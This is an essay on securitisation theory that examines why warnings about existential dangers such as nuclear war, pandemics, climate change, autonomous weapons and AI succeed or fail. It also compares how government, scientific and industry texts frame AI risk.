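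Scientists clearly mattered in the making of the Montreal Protocol, and no state could gain a military advantage over its rivals by producing more ozone-depleting gases. A small number of companies made most of these gases, and DuPont, the largest, came to support international limits in 1986. But the negotiators worked more like ordinary regulators than like people in an emergency. They began with modest targets, gave poorer countries extra time, and tightened the rules as evidence and substitutes improved. So the protocol is good evidence that states can deal with a global danger, but weaker evidence that they must first see it as a threat to human survival.

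Nuclear winter is the theory, published in 1983, that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Sears counted the great powers' response as at least a partial success, but Uchaev and Kvartalnov regard every attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons, or have them treated as a threat to all humanity, as a failure. The American and Soviet arsenals shrank from the late 1980s, but the Cold War was ending by then, so it is difficult to say how much the theory contributed.

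The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev is the best example of a change in beliefs at the top of government. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) attributes his dramatic overtures to the West partly to economic trouble and partly to deep concern about nuclear war. Rendall thinks the overtures opened a chance for radical change, but the West did not take it, and NATO pushed towards Russia's borders instead. If he is right, one convinced leader was not enough to bring about that change.

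AI is the last of the three detailed cases, and Sears followed it from 2014 to the time of writing. He judged that governments had treated AI as a technology for national supremacy, and that the escalating rivalry between the United States and China made agreement less likely. He reached this judgment before governments held their first summit on AI safety in November 2023. Because the case was still open, his judgment is better read as a forecast than as a finding.

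### How the bomb became hard to give up

Sears's theory explains why a warning fails at a particular moment better than it explains why nuclear weapons still exist after 80 years, including a decade when Washington and Moscow were on fairly good terms. Matthew Rendall, who teaches international relations at the University of Nottingham, built on Sears's work to explain this in a January 2026 article in the *European Journal of International Relations*. He describes two mechanisms by which an existentially dangerous technology gets adopted and then locked in.

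One obstacle is disagreement about the danger when a technology is new. The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, is that people can steer a technology most easily at this stage, when they do not yet know or cannot agree how harmful it will be. By the time they agree, too much depends on it. In 1946 leading scientists and even many politicians called for international control of atomic energy or for world government, but the men with the power to grant it were unconvinced or uninterested. Before the danger was widely recognised, alliances, careers and war plans had come to depend on the bomb.

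*A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) describes a similar trap for technology in general. Uncertainty and unequal capacities make it hard for states to cooperate over a new technology, and once the technology matures, they are stuck with earlier choices. A summary from the British International Studies Association gives the example of the many nuclear agreements of the 1980s and 1990s, which closely mirrored the looser arrangements of the 1960s and 1970s. It concludes that states will quite often be either too early or too late.

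The other mechanism is that rare catastrophes are easy to put off. Many people believe that nuclear deterrence makes major wars less frequent, at the price of a far worse war if it ever breaks down. In his 2022 paper Rendall suggested that the annual risk of nuclear war is probably closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. Suppose it is exactly 1 percent, and the same every year. The chance of at least one nuclear war within *n* years is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

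| Period | Chance of at least one nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 4 years, a US presidential term | about 4 percent |
| 50 years | about 40 percent |
| 100 years | about 63 percent |
| 300 years | about 95 percent |

A president who does nothing has a 96 percent chance of leaving office without a nuclear war. One who seriously pursues disarmament has to fight opposition from the military, reassure allies and trust an adversary within the same four years. Each later president faces the same choice, and Rendall argues that inaction could continue until a nuclear war begins.

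The benefits of deterrence also come first. People alive today get whatever protection and status nuclear weapons provide, while much of the expected harm falls on people not yet born. Rendall calls this a "front-loaded good", a term he takes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who applied it to fossil fuels. He does not think that voters reason this coldly. In surveys, many people expect nuclear war to affect them personally but treat it as a problem for later.

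Some of the neglect comes from ordinary habits of mind. Rendall cites estimates that an average American was about as likely to die in an asteroid impact as in a plane crash, because an impact, though very unlikely, could kill almost everyone. People worry more about planes because they hear about crashes. In one experiment, subjects judged one war to be only twice as large as another, though it had killed eight times as many people.

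Rendall calls nuclear war inevitable in the long run, but this assumes that the risk stays roughly constant. If governments halved the annual risk every ten years, starting from 1 percent, the total chance of a nuclear war would never exceed about 18 percent. Rendall accepts that reducing the risk could change the outcome, since his claim is about what happens without major change. Uchaev and Kvartalnov give a reason to doubt that such change will come easily. In the cases they studied, policymakers in a world of separate states tended to "eternalize" global threats, treating them as a permanent condition.

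Rendall thinks the same pattern is likely with climate engineering and possible with AI. He suspects that controlling superintelligent AI could be a long, messy job, and that even a solution might not last. The risk could then look small in any one period but be high overall. Many people who worry about superintelligent AI instead expect one dangerous transition, after which humanity is either safe or finished. Rendall borrows an image from the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top.

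How well this applies to AI depends on when leaders expect the danger. With nuclear weapons, each leader can reasonably hope that the disaster will happen under another leader. A leader who expects dangerous AI within a few years has much weaker grounds for that hope, and would need a different reason to do nothing, such as fear of a rival.

### Warnings with no enemy

Pandemics test Sears's theory because no state gains an advantage over a rival by being unprepared for one. If governments usually reject warnings because they fear other states, they should have listened to warnings about pandemics.

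States mostly did not act on earlier warnings. After the swine flu pandemic of 2009, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions recommended ways to prepare for the next one, and governments never carried out most of the recommendations. In 2019 a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory virus that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 percent of the world economy. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Covid-19 appeared within months. Governments that had not paid for this preparation then closed schools and borders and ordered people to stay at home. Even after that, they funded only a fraction of what preparation for the next pandemic needed.

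So a warning can fail even without national rivalry. The more likely cause here is the one Rendall describes, that the cost comes now and the disaster may come later, under another government. Voters also seem to reward politicians more for spending on relief than for spending on preparation.

The test is imperfect. Most of these panels asked for budgets and laboratories rather than measures outside normal politics, and they warned of tens of millions of deaths rather than the end of humanity, so many of their warnings were not, strictly speaking, securitising moves.

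Climate change, which Sears did include, supports the same point, though. In Australia, the opponents who defeated the climate claim talked about wealth and economic growth, not a foreign enemy. Humanity securitisation lost there to normal politics rather than to national securitisation. A theory built around two competing security narratives has trouble with cases where the audience doesn't want a security narrative at all.

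Governments dealt with the ozone hole even though, like a pandemic, it involved no enemy. One difference is that scientists could show people the hole, and replacing a few gases was a task that governments could finish. Pandemic preparation has to continue every year, and when it works, people see no visible result.

### What ten cases can prove

Sears had three variables and only ten cases. Even if each variable could only be favourable or unfavourable, those ten cases would be spread across eight possible combinations. The cases are not independent either, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. He studied only three cases in depth. With so few, nobody can work out how much each variable contributed, or rule out that the cost of the remedy explains most of the results.

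The choice of cases also matters, because with only four cases, adding one success would noticeably change the record. Belfield suggests that Sears could have included the control of anti-ballistic missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit in 1972. Belfield considers this an excellent example of consensus between great powers.

Sears's definition of macrosecuritisation failure also requires a speaker with a reasonable claim to be heard, so his cases exclude warnings from people without standing. They therefore cannot show whether a speaker's authority makes a warning more likely to be accepted, which was the main question in the dispute over the Russian trawler.

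The most serious complaint is that the definition of macrosecuritisation failure already includes an insufficient response, so saying that such failure leaves humanity in danger only repeats the definition. A reader made this complaint in a 2024 online discussion, after a writer used Sears's thesis to argue that national securitisation is "definitionally" dangerous. The reader objected that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition.

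The writer admitted to poor wording but defended the argument, replying that the claim open to dispute is a historical one, that the victory of national securitisation causes macrosecuritisation failure. The danger follows by definition only if that claim is true, and it could be false. The writer also conceded that the definition is slippery and that effective action might sometimes happen even though macrosecuritisation had failed.

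The reply is correct but incomplete. A fatal crash involves a death by definition, but it is still a discovery that drunk drivers cause more of them. That discovery is possible because police can measure a driver's blood alcohol without looking at the wreck. A test of Sears's claim likewise needs a measure of national securitisation that is separate from the outcome. For Washington in 1946, Stimson's proposal of September 1945 and the advice Truman received on it are better evidence than the fact that the United States kept its bombs, because they predate the decision and record what officials said they feared.

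## What earlier campaigners did after their warnings were refused

A campaigner whose warning has failed can change any part of the securitising move. Suppose a minister in country B calls the power plant across the border an act of war, and the cabinet laughs at her. She has seven options:

- Change the speaker. She asks a respected lung specialist to make the case.
- Change the threat. She talks about poisoned crops instead of ten statistical deaths.
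- Change the referent object. She says the smoke endangers children on both sides of the border.
- Change the measure. She asks for filters instead of air strikes.
- Change the audience. She goes to an international court, or to voters in country A who breathe the same smoke.
- Repeat the claim more forcefully.
- Stop.

The minister's options depend on which of Ruzicka's reasons for failure applies. A speaker without authority needs a better messenger, for example, while a hostile cabinet may be a reason to take the warning elsewhere. But the minister may not know why she failed. Unlike finding a new messenger, asking for filters also has the drawback that she could get everything she asks for and people would still die of the smoke.

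Few of the campaigns that people study chose to stop. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide to campaigning in hard times from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, explains why disarmament campaigners think they should step up their efforts. Hine-Wai Loose of the group Control Arms calls doing so a moral obligation to people in the worst situations, a reason that holds whether or not the campaign is working. Campaigns that gave up seldom write guides, so the record overrepresents those that continued.

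It is also hard to tell a good strategy from good timing. If the lung specialist speaks and an accident at the plant kills 50 people a week later, the cabinet might have acted without him. The evidence for his influence is stronger if the cabinet acted before the accident, or if ministers repeated his arguments when they explained their decision.

### Nuclear disarmament

After the talks on the Baruch Plan failed in 1946, many atomic scientists asked for more than international control of atomic energy. Albert Einstein chaired the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised money to educate the public, and he argued for a world government. Lewis-Jones notes that fear of atomic weapons also led Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, both known for their unsentimental view of power, to consider world government.

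The bigger demand failed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, war broke out in Korea in 1950, and Einstein's committee had closed by 1951. Scientists inside the government did no better. In October 1949 an official committee under Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later Truman ordered the work to continue, and in 1954 the government took away Oppenheimer's security clearance.

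Campaigners made more progress when they changed the threat they warned about. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Scientists and parents' groups began to talk less about a future war and more about the fallout already reaching milk and children's bones. They also narrowed their demand to an end to nuclear tests. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists. That same year the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament marched from London to the weapons plant at Aldermaston. Levornik (2018) looks to that march for lessons in *What the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots can learn*.

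The marchers wanted Britain to give up its bombs, and it did not. The narrower demand, an end to nuclear testing, succeeded in part. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing for nearly three years from late 1958, and in 1963 they signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground. The accident at Bikini and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 helped, but the first pause came four years before the crisis, so Cuba cannot fully explain the change. When President Kennedy presented the treaty on television, he used the campaigners' argument, speaking of children with cancer in their bones and leukaemia in their blood. The new approach probably deserves some of the credit for the treaty. But the treaty did little about the original danger, because testing moved underground and the arsenals kept growing.

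Other scientists sought a different audience. From 1957, the Pugwash conferences brought together experts from both sides of the Cold War, mostly in private, to discuss measures their governments might accept. This was part of a wider shift from disarmament to arms control, which is meant to make war less likely while both sides keep nuclear weapons. In 1967 the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, told the Americans that defences against missiles were morally better than missiles. Five years later his government agreed to limit such defences. Soviet scientists had heard the case against them at Pugwash meetings, which may have helped, although the cost of the systems was a good reason on its own.

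Lewis-Jones thinks claims about human survival will succeed only if states see them as part of their own national security. He favours "common security", the idea that nuclear rivals can be safe only together, which an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme set out in a 1982 report. Arms control fits his argument fairly well, since each government could tell its generals that the limits made the country safer.

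After 2010, a group of governments, the Red Cross and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons took nearly the opposite course. Their humanitarian initiative focused on what one bomb would do to a city and its hospitals rather than on national security. Survivors and doctors spoke at three conferences in 2013 and 2014. The organisers stopped waiting for the nuclear powers and took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In July 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Only the Netherlands, the one NATO member taking part, voted against it.

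No accident or crisis explains this result well, so it was probably due to the new strategy, above all the change of audience. But the campaigners won by leaving out the governments that had refused them. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, and it has not removed any warheads. Its supporters hope it will slowly make the weapons shameful to own, as earlier treaties did with landmines. Russia's nuclear threats after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 suggest this will take a long time, if it happens at all.

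### Climate change

Climate advocates tried security language in earnest in 2007. Eleven retired American generals and admirals called climate change a "threat multiplier", and Britain held the first UN Security Council debate on the subject. China and many developing countries objected that the council was the wrong place to discuss it, and the debate led to no measures. More than 100 states later sponsored a resolution to make climate a regular part of the council's work, but Russia vetoed it in December 2021.

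Boas (2015), in *Climate Migration and Security*, examines how some advocates presented mass movements of climate refugees as a cause of tension and even war, and treats this as a political strategy. The strategy is risky because a government that believes the warning can respond by strengthening its borders, which does nothing to reduce emissions. The referent object, or the thing to be protected, then changes from the planet to the country that fears the migrants.

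Corry's distinction between threat and risk helps explain why threat language suits climate change so badly. Many of the conditions that make the harm possible lie inside the society a government is trying to protect. Most greenhouse gases come from everyday activities like heating, driving and farming, so there is no attacker to defeat and no date when the emergency ends. Corry reread studies that said climate change had become a security issue and argued that much of what they described was the politics of risk, which has its own advantages and dangers.

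His distinction does not show that a security claim could never have worked. In the Second World War, governments rationed petrol and told factories what to make, so they can reorganise everyday life if people accept that there is an emergency. However, those governments had an enemy to point to.

Climate negotiators had more success after they changed what they asked of countries. At Copenhagen in 2009, they failed to agree on a binding successor to the Kyoto Protocol. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and is asked to strengthen it every five years, which is close to what Corry means by precaution. Nearly every state joined, though the United States has since left twice. Projections of warming by 2100 under current policies have fallen from well over 3°C to a little under 3°C. Part of that fall would have happened without the agreement, because solar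 panels and batteries became far cheaper than most forecasters expected, though earlier subsidies in Germany and China helped lower those prices.

Many activists thought this was too slow and returned to the language of emergency. Extinction Rebellion, a British protest group founded in 2018, blocked roads and bridges in London and demanded that the government declare a climate emergency. The House of Commons did so on 1 May 2019, and more than 2,000 national and local authorities worldwide have made similar declarations.

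Hardly any of the climate emergency declarations came with emergency powers. Canada's House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 17 June 2019, and the next day the government approved the expansion of an oil pipeline. Judged by Salter's questions, these legislatures accepted that the threat was existential but gave nobody new powers to deal with it.

In June 2019, Britain wrote into law a target of net zero emissions by 2050. Extinction Rebellion's protests may have made the law pass faster, but they did not start the process. Ministers had asked their official advisers for a plan in October 2018, just after a UN scientific report on the dangers of 1.5°C of warming and two weeks before Extinction Rebellion launched.

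### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon uses its sensors to select and attack targets without a person approving each one. A few academics began calling for a ban in 2004. Other campaigners were the first to refuse them, as the political scientist Charli Carpenter recounted on Duck of Minerva. Writing about the views of leading disarmament organisations in 2009, she quoted one insider as saying, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." In spring 2011, no campaign group had the issue formally on its agenda.

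Others then took up the warning. The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross raised the ethical problems in a speech in late 2011, and Human Rights Watch published a report in 2012 calling for a ban. Within a month nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, which they launched in London in April 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

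Carpenter concludes that a few well-connected organisations decide which causes get a hearing. They judge a cause partly on its merits and partly on how it would affect their relations with other groups. People had long blamed depleted uranium weapons for harming thousands, but campaigners gave them less attention than robots that did not yet exist. A reader of her post suggested other explanations, such as news about drone strikes and the time campaigners had gained after securing a treaty on cluster munitions. Carpenter replied that many such factors mattered as well. Even so, this case is some of the better evidence that changing the speaker can work, because the academics' claim had stayed much the same.

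Governments were harder to persuade. They have discussed the weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any state can block a decision. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main states that used this rule to prevent treaty negotiations. Al Arabiya reported that governments at a review conference in December 2021 agreed only to keep talking.

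Earlier campaigners left the same forum much sooner than the campaign against killer robots did. According to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, opponents of landmines walked out after one failed conference in 1996, and opponents of cluster munitions after one failure in 2006. After the 1996 walkout, Canada led landmine talks in several capitals, where a two-thirds majority could decide. These produced a treaty within 14 months, without Russia or China. The killer robots campaign stayed through two five-year cycles, partly because of the pandemic. It also had more to lose by leaving, because a treaty on autonomous weapons does much less if the states building them stay out, while a landmine treaty can still help its signatories clear their fields.

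The campaigners changed their arguments while they waited. At first they relied heavily on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, point out that this argument is weak because the weapon becomes acceptable if engineers build a machine that can tell them apart. Rosert and Sauer would put human dignity first, because even a machine that aims well can reduce people to data. The campaign later put more emphasis on dignity. Bahçecik (2019), in *Civil Society Responds to the AWS*, had already found subtle shifts in the campaign's arguments as more groups joined.

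It also softened its demand. In 2013 it wanted a complete ban on developing, making or using fully autonomous weapons. By November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a ban on some autonomous weapons and rules for the rest.

From 2023, supporters of a treaty also took the issue to the UN General Assembly in New York. In December 2024 the assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold talks there, and officials from 96 countries came to the first meeting in May 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites autonomous weapons on the battlefield in Ukraine, which officials could no longer dismiss as science fiction. The war also gave armies a stronger reason to want such weapons.

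The Geneva convention held its next review conference in November 2026. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. On 21 November the conference gave experts two years to draw up an international instrument and advise whether it should be binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop". The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered-down, in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

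After 13 years, the states that had blocked negotiations allowed the drafting of rules to begin. Growing support elsewhere does not explain this well. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) mentions that 163 states backed a call for negotiations in October 2026, about as many as had voted for the milder resolution in 2024. The move to New York may have given the United States and Russia a reason to keep the subject in Geneva, where each has a veto. The fighting in Ukraine may have made refusal look worse. Or the timetable may have been the reason, since the experts had just finished three years of work and the next review conference was five years away. The American and Russian delegations' instructions would help to settle the question, but they are not public.

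### Whether repeated alarm costs credibility

After ten years, the robot campaign had almost 200 member organisations and the support of more than 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners, but no treaty. Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, blame what they call over-securitisation, which means making a problem look more urgent than it would in a debate among experts. As more groups joined, the message became less consistent and more emotional. Campaigners also tied the weapons to other fears, and journalists illustrated the subject with the Terminator films.

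This meant opponents could condemn killer robots and continue their own weapons programmes. In 2018 Russia proposed to define fully autonomous weapons as those that work "without any participation of an operator". Few weapons under development would meet that definition, because a person still switches them on and chooses where to send them. Solovyeva and Hynek suggest a calmer debate among experts, aimed at the most that all states would accept.

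Their evidence shows that alarm was not enough, but not that it did harm. A quieter campaign would have faced the same armies wanting the same weapons. Opponents of landmines also relied on horror, and they had a treaty about five years after forming their coalition. Campaigners had not obviously softened their language before the decision of November 2026, since Human Rights Watch had spoken of "existential dangers" nine days earlier. However, they got a group of experts looking for wording that every state could accept, much like what Solovyeva and Hynek had recommended.

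Weather forecasting provides more direct evidence that false alarms reduce credibility. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false, presumably because people there had learned to ignore the sirens.

Warnings about human survival can rarely be proved false, unlike a tornado warning, which a family can check within the hour. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* introduced its Doomsday Clock in 1947 at seven minutes to midnight, and in January 2025 it stood at 89 seconds. The absence of a nuclear war doesn't prove the clock wrong, because the clock doesn't predict a date, but people may still get used to it. A campaigner who names a year takes a larger risk, because the audience will remember the date when it passes.

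## What official and expert texts on AI say is under threat

Anyone who warns about AI has to say who or what is in danger, just as climate campaigners had to choose between the planet and the nation. This choice is fairly easy to study because most of the warnings are public documents. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analyses 25 American texts for what each author presented as the danger, what they wanted to protect and how they wanted to protect it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells both work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the study.

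### Twenty-five American texts

The texts came from US government bodies, American scientific organisations and experts, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. To find government documents, the researchers searched the websites of departments such as State and Homeland Security for texts that explicitly linked AI to national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They also kept texts that took a mixed or contrary view, to avoid collecting only those that suited a hypothesis.

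They then labelled passages in the texts with 30 codes. A sentence about a rival's military AI, for example, might get both "adversary" and "militarization". They took the first codes from securitisation theory and added others after a round of reading. They counted how often they had used each code and checked which codes appeared together. They used "security" most often, 1,367 times, compared with 1,135 for "risk", 383 for "threat" and 255 for "adversary".

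The main contrast is between a report by the National Security Commission on AI, a body that advised the president and Congress, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which told federal agencies how to manage AI. The figures are shares of all the codings in each document.

| Code | Commission's report | Biden's executive order |
|---|---|---|
| "Militarization" | 10.67% | 1.60% |
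| "Regulation" | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission referred to China 696 times. In a 2020 Congressional Research Service report, also about national security, "militarization" made up 43.7 percent of codings. In Biden's order, "risk" alone made up 42.24 percent.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that security bodies write about adversaries, executive departments write about risks, and scientists mostly write about humanity. Two of the 25 texts contained no security claim. In one, from September 2024, the State Department treated AI as an ordinary policy subject, naming no enemy and nothing that needed protection.

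Their other counts also suggest that authors use separate vocabularies. "Militarization" occurred with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic". "Regulation" occurred with "catastrophic" 19 times and with "adversary" once.

But the commission and the White House both treated the nation as the referent object. Biden's order also mentioned "national security dangers", including in biotechnology and critical infrastructure. The commission worried about a rival state, while the White House worried about what AI systems might do or help people do, and wanted testing and reporting. So an official can say the nation is under threat without naming a foreign enemy.

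Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think much of the pattern arises because each institution describes AI in the way that suits its mandate. They also consider whether it depends on who is president, since most of the threat-based texts date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call this inconclusive, partly because an order Trump signed in December 2020 reads more like a risk-based text. They may also have one date wrong. They list the commission's text as its interim report of November 2019, but 696 mentions of China would better fit the much longer final report of March 2021, when Biden was president.

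A simpler explanation is that each document reflects the task it was written for. A commission on national security will naturally discuss enemies, and a president instructing agencies will discuss rules. To separate the effect of the institution from that of the task, researchers would need several bodies' answers to the same question, such as their replies to one consultation.

The study also cannot show how common such language is in American policy, because the researchers searched for documents that linked AI to security or risk. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) covers a much larger and more varied collection. It used AI models to score 883 policy texts on attributes including national security, industrial policy, civil and human rights, and safety. Some of these attributes often scored high in the same document, particularly in policies on cybersecurity, so the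 vocabularies may mix more than the contrast between two documents suggests.

The press is the weakest part of the sample. Two outlets are too few to represent American journalism, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report no separate results for either. The commentary they quote comes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the Science Media Centre in Britain. They also do not report checking whether a second person would have assigned the same codes.

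They recommend risk-based securitisation because they expect it to produce more lasting and cooperative policies. That expectation is reasonable, but it comes from the theory, since the 25 texts contain no information about which policies lasted.

### One sentence about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published one of the best-known warnings about AI. In the single sentence of its *Statement on AI Risk*, the signatories wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a "global priority", along with other dangers to society as a whole, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

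The securitising actors are the signatories, who include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so some of the people giving the warning were also building the technology. The threat is extinction, though the sentence does not explain how AI would cause it. The referent object is humanity, which the sentence implies but does not name.

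The statement lacks the other parts of a securitising move. The signatories did not say who should make AI a priority, what anyone should do or how soon. In Balzacq's terms they conveyed no deadline, and they proposed no extraordinary measure of the kind the Copenhagen School looks for. This was probably deliberate, since a sentence that proposes no policy is easier for hundreds of people to sign. The centre said it wanted to open up discussion and make it widely known that many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Those aims are closer to getting an issue into politics than to asking for emergency powers.

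The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gave journalists a stronger warning than the statement itself. Its headline puts the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", whereas the signatories had only asked for it to be a priority alongside nuclear war.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the sentence as threat-based, citing the word "extinction", the comparison with nuclear war and what they read as a call for urgent action. The case for calling it risk-based is about as strong. The sentence uses "risk" or "risks" twice and never uses "threat", and "mitigating" suggests managing a danger rather than defeating it.

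### What the scientists' dialogues asked for

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of leading AI scientists from China and the West. Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first one near Oxford in October 2023. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the text they agreed on. In Beijing the following March, they signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which recalls how scientists and governments helped prevent a nuclear catastrophe in the Cold War. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued from Venice that September, urges states to keep safety work separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

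A meeting in Shanghai in 2025 repeated the call for red lines, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) says the fifth dialogue, held in London in April 2026, focused on attacks by people using AI.

| Statement | Source of the danger | What is under threat | What the signatories asked for | When |
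|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | AI, in some unstated way | Humanity, by implication | A "global priority" | No date |
| Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse, or AI that escapes control | Humanity | Registration, audits, and shutdown of any system that crosses a red line | The coming decades |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Misuse, or AI that escapes control | Humanity | Five red lines, with access to world markets for countries whose rules enforce them | "Within our lifetimes" |
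| Venice, September 2024 | Misuse, or AI that escapes control | All of humanity | Emergency agreements between states, and later an international regime to prevent the most dangerous models | At any time |
| London, April 2026 | Terrorists, criminals and individuals using AI | Infrastructure, national security and society | Testing and delayed release of some models, limits on access, and DNA screening | Within a year for cyberattacks |

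Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classified the first three IDAIS statements as risk-based because the scientists wanted governments to handle AI through regulation. But the scientists in Oxford asked for the power to shut down an AI system and every copy of it, and those in Venice wanted states eventually to prevent some models from being built. These demands go much further than anything in the extinction statement, yet the researchers put that statement in the more drastic category. Their labels therefore reflect a text's tone more than its demands.

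The finding that scientists write about humanity is also based on texts from overlapping groups of people. Bengio, Russell and Zhang signed the extinction statement and helped convene the dialogues. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe these texts as the work of American organisations, but half of the dialogues' convenors work in Beijing.

The London statement came too late for their study, and it departs from the pattern they found. The full English text, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), never uses the words "humanity", "existential" or "extinction". The signatories warned that people with few resources would soon be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could. They mentioned loss of control over AI near the end, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead". They still wanted the United States and China to cooperate, but they appealed to each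 country's own security.

The signatories may have concluded that governments respond better to such reasons. But the danger had also become more concrete, because by then AI models could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. The meeting was also about AI-enabled attacks, so its agenda alone could explain much of the wording. Early drafts or interviews with the signatories would help show which of these explanations mattered most.

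Companies changed their language more sharply. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind both signed the extinction statement. In 2025, the US government asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) says the major AI companies thoroughly adopted the language of national security in their replies. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote of a "global AI competition". The two heads may not have changed their minds, since their companies were now asking a particular government for particular policies. Reading only one of these texts would mislead a researcher about what the companies told people.

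### Counting words in "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who went on to found an AI investment firm, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He expected AI far more capable than people within a few years and wanted the US government to take charge of building it. The critic who applied Sears's thesis to the essay that year counted some of its terms:

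- "National security" appears 31 times.
- "Humanity" appears six times.
- "Existential" appears seven times. Three of these refer to an "existential race" with China, and only one refers unambiguously to the danger that AI poses to humanity.

The critic infers that Aschenbrenner made the United States the referent object and China the threat, and that "humanity" was an afterthought. He also thinks the essay could help bring about the race it describes if officials believe it and act on it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells independently classify the essay in a similar way, noting that Aschenbrenner wrote of protecting the "free world", with the United States as its representative.

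The counts fit other parts of Aschenbrenner's essay, including his statement that "the United States must win". But he also thought a lead of one or two years over China would give American developers time to make superintelligent AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would not. In his argument, national victory is partly a means of protecting everyone, which counting the word "humanity" does not capture. One could reject this reasoning, as the critic does, and still find that he took the danger from AI itself seriously.

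Word counts are also hard to interpret without a comparison. Thirty-one mentions would be a lot in a short article, but "Situational Awareness" is as long as a book.

### Security in Chinese texts

In China, the government has been the main securitising actor. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) examined official discourse and concluded that the central government was presenting AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. By contrast, scientists and company leaders addressed the extinction statement to anyone who might act. Another difference is that the Chinese government wanted people to develop AI faster.

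Zeng traces this language to old anxieties about China's technology, the leadership's concern for regime security, and rivalry with other great powers. He warns that it could turn Chinese AI policy inward and harm the industry it was meant to help. He also argues, in a book, that economic aims drive China's AI policies more than security does. The two positions are compatible if officials use talk of security to get people working towards economic goals.

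The success of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, made Chinese leaders fear both that China would fall behind the United States and that the technology would undermine official ideology and the regime (Zeng, 2025, *ChatGPT as a security threat*). The government responded with rules on generative AI to preserve stability at home. The referent object here is the Communist Party's rule, although officials may describe it as the nation or humanity.

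Zeng (2025), in *International Affairs*, found that Chinese strategists admired American AI and wrote about catching up with it, not overtaking it. But a popular story in Washington was that China was already ahead.

Translation makes Chinese texts harder to classify because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Choosing "AI security" over "AI safety" makes a document sound like a securitising move rather than a text about engineering.

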